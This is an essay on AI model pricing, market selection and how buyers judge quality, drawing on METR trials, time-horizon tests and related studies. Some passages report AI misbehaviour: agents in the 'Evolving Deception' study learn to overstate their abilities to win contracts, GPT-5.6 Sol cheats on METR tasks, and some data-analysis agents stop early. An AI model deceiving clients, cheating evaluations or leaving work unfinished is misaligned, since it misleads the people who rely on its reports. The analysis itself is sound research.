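Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of completing a task fell. The token counts behind that result came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, by tracking the cheapest way to complete a task. Zhu's data can't refute that estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

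*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted 60 model prices into tiers. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier, below $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Among flagship models, which cost more than $5, the fitted trend explained only 3% of the variation in 12 prices.

The definition of the tiers probably produces part of this result. If a flagship's successor sells for $4, it falls outside the flagship tier, so the price cut doesn't count as a fall in flagship prices. Du's example of the middle tier starts with GPT-4 at $30 and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2.

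| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to early 2025 | Cheapest token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cheapest completed task at a fixed level | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Du | Cheapest tier, any quality | 1.9-fold |
| Zhu | Token at constant capability, whole market | 1.7-fold |
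| Zhu | Token from the same model | 1.07-fold |

The rows cover different periods, but the gap between them is far too large for that to explain. The gap is roughly what buyers save by switching models. A buyer who stays with one version saves about 7% a year, while one who keeps moving to the cheapest model that reaches the same score may save 80% or more.

There is some evidence that buyers respond to this reward. Zhu weighted 56 models by their token usage on OpenRouter in 2025, and the fall in quality-adjusted prices steepened from about 86% to 95% a year. That would happen if buyers were moving to models that offered more capability for the money. But the margins of error overlap, and the data come from a single gateway.

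### How developers make a model cheap

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold fall in price per year to better algorithms, and a smaller fall to cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Algorithms here include every method of getting the same answer with less computation, such as distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce much of a larger model's skill.

Another approach is to use only part of the model for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups and uses only a few of the groups each time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token, about one in 18. Among open-weight models, Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture models did best at moderate and high cost, while dense models, which use all their weights every time, were the cheapest way to get a low score. They suggest that a group of weights needs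 a minimum size to be useful. Mixture models also tend to be newer, so better data or training may account for some of their lead.

Developers can also store each weight less precisely. A model with 671 billion weights takes up about 1,340 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 340 at 4 bits. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer ran some 35,000 experiments on this in 2022, testing models on short questions, and found that 4 bits nearly always gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory.

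The simplest way to save money is to let the model reason less before it answers, so that it writes less. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), the text a coding agent wrote made up only about 3% of its tokens, because the agent kept rereading the same files. At the list prices of Moonshot's Kimi K3, however, that 3% accounted for at least half of the cost.

The study ran five repair tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. On four of them, agents succeeded nearly every time under almost all conditions. The clearest loss came on one of those four, where an agent given only the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With ten better-organised descriptions of the same fault, the average was 99.6%. Low effort therefore did little harm when someone had already done the thinking that the report left out. A buyer who tried the cheap setting only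 on well-described tasks would not discover that it fails more often on poorly described ones.

Errors compound, so a loss of accuracy that goes unnoticed in a short test can be large on a long task. Published measurements of these savings mostly use short tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much accuracy is lost on long ones.

Agents can also be cheap because they stop early. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, groups models as "investigators", "premature answerers" and "early stoppers". Investigators cost an average of $1.97 per task, premature answerers $0.18 and early stoppers $0.15. Some of this gap reflects lower prices per token, but judging by the names of the cheaper groups, some also seems to reflect unfinished work.

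### Sending each task to the cheapest adequate model

A router is a program that decides which model should handle each request. Some routers predict a request's difficulty in advance. Others try a cheap model first, check its answer, and pass the request to an expensive model only if the check fails. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that FrugalGPT, a router of the second kind, could match GPT-4 on some sets of questions at up to 98% lower cost. In 2024, Isaac Ong and colleagues trained routers that kept 95% of GPT-4's performance. These routers cut costs by more than 85% on a conversation test but only about 35% on school arithmetic, so the savings depend heavily on the task.

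The checker that decides which tasks go to the more expensive model matters as much as the models. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with a model from the Chinese GLM family, at October 2026 prices. Suppose GLM can do 60% of such tasks and Astra can do all of them. If a perfect checker sends only GLM's failures to Astra, the average cost is $0.055 + 0.4 × $8.46 = $3.44, which is 59% less than using Astra for every task, with no loss of quality.

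If the checker wrongly accepts half of GLM's failures, the average cost drops to $1.75 and a fifth of the finished work is wrong. A worse checker makes the system look cheaper. Checking is easy when a program has tests to pass but hard when an answer's faults appear only months later.

### A market in two parts

Open-weight models processed 7% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in December 2025 and 71% in September 2026, but accounted for only about 23% of spending in September. An average token from an open-weight model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so they compete on price.

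The average price per token did not fall to match this shift. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, though they received under 4% of June's spending. The average price per token rose by almost 20% in May and stayed flat in June. Customers were moving routine work to cheap models, while the price per token of leading closed models rose by about 12% in June. In terms of the Price equation, switching to cheap models lowered the average and costlier use of closed models raised it.

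OpenAI's fitness in June depended heavily on the measure. Customers sent it less but more expensive work, so its share of tokens fell from 12.5% to 10.3%, a fitness of 0.82, while its share of spending rose from 13.3% to 16.1%, a fitness of 1.21.

The two parts of the market are used for different kinds of work. Consumer products accounted for 43% of June's tokens and 26% of spending, and business products for 46% of tokens and 60% of spending. Anthropic took at least 72% of the money spent on coding agents, back-office agents and app building, which Vercel describes as the uses where mistakes have the worst consequences. This matches what Gundlach and colleagues found on the science questions, where open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost and closed models made the fewest errors.

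The boundary can move. In mid-June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model aimed at long jobs, at about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8. Its daily token use on the gateway grew about 50-fold in two weeks. The number of customers grew much faster, so many were probably only trying it out.

Price also fails to explain some choices between models that score equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna tied on Databricks' coding test, but Opus reportedly cost 32 times as much per task. Even so, Opus's share of Databricks' gateway rose sharply that autumn. Its buyers may have thought the test missed something, or a few dollars per task may have mattered little compared with an engineer's salary.

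Du draws a similar distinction from the history of reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 arrived a few weeks later at $0.55. Du concludes that o1's high price reflected market power rather than cost. That conclusion assumes o1 cost about as much to run as R1, which outsiders can't check. Either way, flagship prices rose again within months, when OpenAI released o3 at $10.

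### When a market charges only for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had no such division, because every agent did the same calculations under the same rule. Accuracy fell to 10% when the market charged for tokens and rose to 94% when it fined wrong answers.

Accuracy also rose to 67% in the neutral condition, which removed agents at random, but prompt rewriting probably explains less of the climb to 94% under fines than that figure suggests. Accuracy ended significantly higher under fines than in the neutral condition. Fewer prompts were also rewritten under fines, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with two in the neutral condition.

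The effect of selection on token use is less clear. Token use rose from 312 to 443 tokens per answer under fines, but it also rose from 310 to 383 in the neutral condition, and the two final figures are not reliably different. Selection therefore explains the fall to 160 tokens in the market that charged for tokens, but not necessarily the rise in the market with fines. Longer answers were also more accurate in the neutral condition (correlation 0.78), so the link between brevity and error comes from the model, and selection on price only favored shorter answers.

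Pilgrim and colleagues describe their design as deliberately minimal. They tuned some settings in a pilot, and agents competed without trading or communicating. Most importantly, no condition priced both tokens and accuracy, and they propose such a mixed market as a follow-up.

Their figures allow a rough guess at how one would turn out. By the end, the average agent in the market with fines used 443 tokens and got 94% of answers right, while the average agent in the market with token charges used 160 and got 10% right. At one unit per token, the first agent costs 283 units more per answer but makes 0.84 fewer errors. Its total cost is lower if each error costs more than 283 / 0.84 ≈ 337 units.

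The experiment's fine was 500 units, so a market with both charges would probably have favoured careful agents, provided that it paid enough per answer to keep either kind in business. If customers noticed only two out of three wrong answers, however, the expected fine would be 333 units, just under the threshold, so the terse agents would win. The exact threshold is unreliable because agents with prompts of intermediate length might beat both kinds, but a lower chance of detection always helps the terse ones.

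### What a developer earns by building a better model

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how large a model a company should train if it wants to maximise profit. In their theory, each customer has a minimum quality and buys only if the model reaches it. A better model therefore earns more by attracting customers for whom earlier ones were not good enough. Profit is

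π = p t − (6nd + 2nt) / E

where t is the number of tokens sold and p their price, n is the number of weights, d is the number of training tokens, and E is how many calculations a dollar buys. Training costs 6nd calculations once, while every token sold costs another 2n. Once a company has sold three times as many tokens as it trained on, serving customers has cost more than training did. Extra weights raise the cost of every sale, so the most profitable model is smaller than the best one the company could build.

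Hao and Merrill then compared the theory with the actual growth in training computation, which is about 5-fold a year. In their default case, where each further improvement in quality adds less to what customers will pay, profitable growth is at most about 4.1-fold a year. 5-fold growth is profitable only if customers value extra quality almost as much as they valued earlier gains. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, profitable growth would be at most about 4.7-fold, even in the most generous case.

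The theory assumes a single seller, and Hao and Merrill leave competition for future work. With rivals, a company might overspend on training to avoid falling behind, or it might cut back because a competitor's cheap model already satisfies most customers. The theory also assumes that customers know a model's quality when they buy. If they can't tell whether a model reaches the minimum quality, they might pay for one that doesn't, and a developer could then profit by cutting quality.

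### When cheapness and quality pull apart

Performance and price have mostly improved together over time. On competition mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues found that a budget of $0.10 bought about the same score as $1.00 bought three months earlier, so buyers who can wait lose little by refusing to pay more. On the science questions, though, scores improved only about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant, so roughly half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

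A cheaper model is the better buy if the saving per task exceeds the extra chance of failure multiplied by what a failure costs. A mistake in sorting product reviews costs almost nothing, so the cheaper model is easily the better buy. Long jobs are different because, as Epoch AI points out, harder tasks often need more steps, so models write more and each task costs more. Even so, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost only about 3% as much as a person on tasks so long that the models succeed about half the time.

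At that rate, a job that would cost $10,000 from a person costs about $300 from a leading model. A model at a tenth of the price saves $270. If a failure means paying a person $10,000 to redo the work, the saving disappears once the cheaper model fails 2.7 percentage points more often. Buyers who know this should choose quality for long jobs, and the spending on Vercel's gateway suggests that many do. But buyers see the saving on this month's bill, while a failure may take a year to show.

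## Can buyers see which model serves them better in the long run?

A buyer can compare two models' prices in a minute, but may need more than a year to compare how well they plan a year's work. Economists have classified products by how long buyers need to judge them since the 1970s.

In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which customers can check before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from experience qualities, which they learn only by using the product, such as the taste of a wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which customers find hard to judge even after using the product. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, mention repairs and taxi rides as examples. Someone whose car runs again after a repair can't tell whether it needed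 a new gearbox, and a stranger in a city can't tell whether the taxi driver took a detour.

A single AI model has qualities of all three kinds. Its price is a search quality, its tone is an experience quality, and the soundness of its long-term advice is mostly a credence quality. Which kind matters most depends on the task.

| Task | When the buyer can judge the result | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|
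| Fixing a program that fails a test | Within minutes, by running the test again | Experience, close to search |
| Writing a routine email | On reading it | Experience |
| Adding a feature to an app | Over months, as users report faults | Experience, but slow |
| Drafting a contract | Only if a dispute arises, perhaps never | Credence |
| Running a firm's strategy for a year | After a year, with nothing to compare it with | Credence |

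Models are easiest to compare when the task is to fix code that fails a test. For a few dollars, a buyer can give five models the same bug and see which fixes pass before choosing a regular supplier.

A year-long strategy is hard to judge even after the year ends. Suppose a firm lets a model set its prices and choose its suppliers, and profit rises by 8%. The firm can't tell from that result whether another model would have achieved 12%, or whether it was a good year in which every competitor gained 10%.

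Good products can also disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Suppose a developer could make its model more reliable on year-long work by spending one cent more per task. If it raises its price by a cent and buyers can't see the added reliability, it loses customers. The selection term for reliability would then be negative, as it was in the hypothetical market of Ash, Birch and Cedar.

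### Choosing by an early signal

Most buyers have some early signal, such as a benchmark score, a week's trial or a colleague's recommendation. How much it helps depends on its correlation r with the model's long-run quality, where r is 1 if the signal ranks models perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose that both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A model whose signal is s above average then has, on average, a quality r × s above average. The highest of 20 signals is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a buyer who picks that model can expect an advantage over a random choice of

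1.87 × r

standard deviations. With r = 0.9 the advantage is 1.68, and with r = 0.3 it is 0.56.

If models complete 50% of year-long projects on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the buyer with the strong signal gets a model that completes about 67%, and the buyer with the weak signal gets one that completes about 56%. A perfect signal would give 69%. The buyer with the weak signal also gets a worse-than-average model more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for the buyer with the strong signal.

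A larger choice of models does little to make up for a weak signal. With 200 models instead of 20, the buyer with r = 0.3 has a total gain of 0.82 standard deviations. To gain 1.68, that buyer would have to choose from tens of millions of models.

A signal also becomes less useful among models that already score well. If a shortlist has half the usual spread in scores, a correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.72 and one of 0.3 to about 0.15, because scores differ less while everything the score doesn't measure varies as much as before.

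### Why a year's record never builds up

The best evidence of how well a model handles a year-long project would come from using it for the whole year. On Vercel's gateway, a model's use halves about every six weeks. A firm that switched models every six weeks would use nine versions during a one-year project, and nobody could credit the result to any one of them. A firm that kept the same version throughout could judge that version, but by then it would have had eight successors and its developer might have withdrawn it. If a new version comes out every six weeks, the newest one never has a record longer than six weeks.

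A developer's reputation lasts longer than its models, but it can become a weaker guide to quality as versions are replaced. If each version's long-run quality has a correlation of 0.9 with the next version's, and depends on earlier versions only through the one before, the correlation falls to 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, over eight replacements. Even a perfect record of last year's versions would then give a buyer an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations, less than half of what the strong signal gives.

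This also means that nobody can yet measure r for year-long work. The evidence there is compares impressions with outcomes over hours or months.

### METR's trials

Software provides the best evidence on whether first impressions are right, because programmers leave records of their work. In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one.

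The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%), but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

Those figures describe tools that programmers have since replaced. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the first group and 4% less for the second, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. People who are convinced that a tool helps become reluctant to join an experiment that could show whether they are right. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which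 probably put off others.

METR's other estimates are higher but depend more on judgment. METR (2026) compared how long seven of its own staff spent on tasks with a language model's guess at how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, which METR's researcher calls a soft upper bound on the real gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of the work had risen only 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on how METR worded the question. Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. Two of them had public work that METR could check, and METR judged that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

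The newest experiment comes closer to a buyer's question because it compares two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment shows that people can fairly measure a difference between models when everyone does the same task and the result is timed.

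The gap between impression and outcome looks larger at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR, which spent eleven weeks examining the company, found that its models' benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher can write code much faster and still wait just as long for computing power. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR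 had found most informative.

Even large overestimates don't prove that buyers choose the wrong model. If programmers overrate every model by the same amount, they still rank the models correctly, and r is unaffected. Their impressions mislead them only if they overrate some models more than others. The flattering chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested are an example, since people rated them more highly while becoming less willing to repair their relationships.

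### Activity and results

Programming also has stages between a first impression and a finished product. A programmer saves changes in bundles called commits, asks colleagues to review them, and eventually packages the program as a release that others can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone equally active in the same calendar week a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, programmers made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

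Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily extra AI output can replace human effort. At zero it couldn't replace any. Suppose code C and human effort H count equally at one stage of production. Output is then

(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

and if human effort stays the same, ten times as much code raises output by 26%. A million times as much code also raises it by 26%, because people have no time to deal with the rest.

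A company that compares coding models by how much code they produce is therefore measuring the stage where differences are largest. A model that writes twice as much code as another might add almost nothing to what the company ships, and a model whose code takes less time to review might be more useful.

The gains shrank further when the software reached its users. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may provide much of the benefit.

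Surveys of companies show a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share whose company was using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Eight in ten of all respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same as the 39% in 2025 (PPC Land, *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*).

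The comparison is a little biased against AI, because the profit figure also covers smaller companies, where the use of agents at scale stayed at 22%, and because profits may take more than a year to respond. The 37% is also an opinion about a credence quality, since managers have to guess what profit would have been without AI. Chief information officers seem no more certain of the benefits. In a Gartner survey that Big Technology reported in October 2026, 13% of them thought their organisations had gained significant or transformational value from AI.

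### Bidders that misstate their abilities

An early signal gets weaker when sellers learn how to influence it. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which two AI agents competed for each of 50 contracts. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timetable. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. GPT-4o also compared the claims with the profiles and counted falsehoods, but this audit did not affect the client's choice. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

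The agents won much more often after this revision, even when nobody had told them they could lie. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the win rate rose from 8% to 44% and the share of turns with a falsehood from 52% to 68%. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives such agents towards deception.

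The results support a weaker conclusion. Before revising anything, the agents told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions but won at most 10% of their bids, so lying alone did not win contracts. Agents instructed to become more honest also did well, and Gemini won every contract with this instruction. But by the paper's count, these Gemini and Kimi agents made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without such guidance, although they made them in fewer of their turns.

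The better evidence that deception has an advantage is that deceptive strategies transferred more easily to new contracts. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed on one contract and tried them on nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after guidance towards deception, while Qwen won about two thirds after guidance towards honesty. But nine contracts is a small sample. The paper also calls deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that rival strategies couldn't displace it, but the agents revised their instructions only once, which is too few revisions to test that.

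In Ying and colleagues' market, the client never found out whether the winner could do the work, and a bidder caught lying lost nothing in later rounds. They acknowledge that the market leaves out reputation. It is more like buying a year-long service once, on the seller's word, than ordering from the same supplier every month. In the first kind of market, r falls as more sellers inflate their claims, and inviting extra bidders helps little.

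### Tests on a firm's own work

Large firms can test models on their own work instead of relying on sellers' claims or public rankings. Databricks (2026) did this on several million lines of its own code before adopting GLM 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index.

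Such tests can also show which parts of a firm's work a model does well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. A buyer who knew only the average would overestimate how well the agents write that code.

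A firm's own tests should have a higher r than a public benchmark, because the tasks are closer to the work the firm will give the model. A small group of companies accounts for most of the spending, so these tests matter more than you would expect from the number of firms running them.

But the tests cover only short tasks. The longest in OpenAI's figures would take a person eight hours, as would the work in METR's pilot, and eight hours is less than half a percent of a working year. If a project consisted of 50 dependent eight-hour tasks and errors weren't repaired, a model that completes 97% of such tasks would finish the project about 22% of the time, and one that completes 99% would finish it about 61% of the time. To detect the two-point difference on single tasks reliably, a firm would have to try each model on roughly 760 tasks and check every result.

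Longer tests would show such differences more directly, but new models come out while the tests are running. With a new version every six weeks, a firm's three-month trial would end after two successors to the tested model had gone on sale.

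## Has skill at long tasks risen, and did the market cause it?

Few buyers can run long trials of their own, but METR has tested models on progressively longer tasks since 2025. It measures or estimates how long each task takes a person with the right skills, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the human time increases. METR then reports the model's time horizon, which is the human working time at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50%.

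A model with a 16-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, though it may finish such a task in one hour.

### From an hour to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | at least 16 hours |
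| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first four figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, a set of tasks METR (2026) introduced in January. The last comes from a newer set, which METR described on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. The table gives nearly the same rate, since horizons rose from one hour to 40 in about 18 months, which is 5.3 doublings, or one about every 3.4 months.

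The longest time horizon estimates are the least certain. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. A model able to do half of all such tasks could easily pass anywhere from 10 to 21 of the 31 by chance. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Opus 4.6's margin of error as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent rate of progress, models would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that many of the figures for how long humans take on long tasks are guesses.

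By early 2026, METR (2026) considered the task set nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost everything in it. METR treats any time horizon above 16 hours on this set as unreliable. It also warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it measures some models late and skips others.

Cheating can distort a measured horizon even more than luck can. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. A buyer could therefore have ranked Sol above or below a rival.

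The November set includes much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of the times it gives for people to complete them are estimates. It also includes a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's use, and METR's staff found none of the designs good enough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

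### Freelance jobs and a vending machine

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test agents on freelance projects that clients had already paid for. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, an average of about 25 hours each. An agent does a whole project, and human evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered.

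When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects, or six. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder. Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly reached 41.3% in November, which would be 99 projects. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers this one of the most important gains among Anthropic's published results.

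Some of the earlier rise came from the test conditions. Fable 5 worked in Anthropic's own coding tool, with up to 24 hours and $150 for each project. A second agent criticised its work, and Fable 5 kept revising until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, scored 4.2% in a different harness.

The 41.3% score can be compared with the earlier scores only if people judged the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human evaluators on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people passed 6.3%. An AI judge has trouble operating professional software, so it misses faults that a client would find. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to come from was crude and unfinished.

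The index doesn't measure skill at long tasks, even though its projects are long. The Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A higher score therefore shows that agents can do more kinds of paid work, but it is only weak evidence of whether they can make a long series of decisions without going off track.

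Simulated businesses test that more directly. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. Its score is the money in its account at the end. Fable 5.2 did poorly. Andon Labs reports that the model paid 40% more for stock, placed orders too small to earn bulk discounts, had trouble with memory, and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as tests.

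Mowshowitz quotes critics who point out that the complaints were part of a test and that the model's instructions were misleading. He also suspects that the simulated suppliers negotiate oddly, since overpaying by 40% shouldn't be possible. Fable 5.2 may be bad at running a business, or it may run one differently when it has reason to expect a trap, and the bank balance is consistent with either explanation.

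### The same models at work

Developers' records of their own work give much lower figures than METR's tests. In OpenAI's figures for October, agents working alone failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

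In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam estimates that the tasks agents can do 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's results to current models are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively.

Some of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of at least three- to fourfold. Naam blames it on benchmarks' bias towards neat tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. He is probably right about the bias, but his multiples are rough because they compare a measurement with an extrapolation.

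Research questions without a known answer are harder still. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, though repeating one with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

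AI systems have become much better at long tasks by most measures, but they have improved most on tasks with a clear right answer.

### Five possible causes

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Developers train models on long tasks with checkable results | Fast gains in coding and mathematics, slow gains where no program can score the answer |
| Skill at short tasks extends to long ones | Gains on all kinds of work, and success that falls steadily as tasks get longer |
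| Long tasks split into parts that a program can check | Large gains on work that divides easily, and from using more agents |
| Buyers pay for agents that work unattended | Gains that follow demand, and slower progress in models with few customers |
| Developers use their own models, so failures reach the people who train them | The fastest gains on developers' own kinds of work, and faster progress once staff rely on agents |

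Several of these could be true at once, but they don't all fit the evidence equally well.

Training on tasks with checkable results fits the timing of the gains well. Horizons doubled roughly every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, but every three to four months from 2024. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model to reason at length after large-scale reinforcement learning. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. The models' poor results on METR's judgment tasks also fit this explanation.

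Gains on the Remote Labor Index are harder to explain by training on tasks that a program can score. No program can reliably judge a ring design or an animated advertisement, yet the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. A better harness explains part of the rise, and some of the work, such as web apps, has features that a program can check. But the size of the rise suggests that skills also spread to tasks that training can't score.

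Skill at long tasks may have risen because models got better at the short steps within them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It argues that agents fail more often because they struggle to string actions together than because they lack the skills for single steps. If errors occur at a constant rate during a task, a model that makes a tenth as many can complete tasks ten times as long, without special training on long tasks.

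If agents made errors at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square their chance of success, because the longer task is like two shorter ones in a row. In OpenAI's figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so they should have completed about 21% of four-to-eight-hour ones, but they completed 35%. In March, the prediction would have been 5% and the actual rate was 13%. Agents also failed on short tasks more often than a constant error rate implies. At a constant rate, 46% success at about three hours would put the 80% horizon near 50 minutes, but Naam's figure is 16.

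So the kind of task seems to matter more than its length, as it does on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's staff may also give agents only the long tasks that look suitable, which would raise the success rate on long tasks. A steady fall in error rates is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for which tasks agents can do.

Mowshowitz reports that 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 together wrote out a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is about 30,000 hours of work, or 15 working years, but the work was split into parts, and an error in one part of a Lean proof shows up at once, so the agent can try again.

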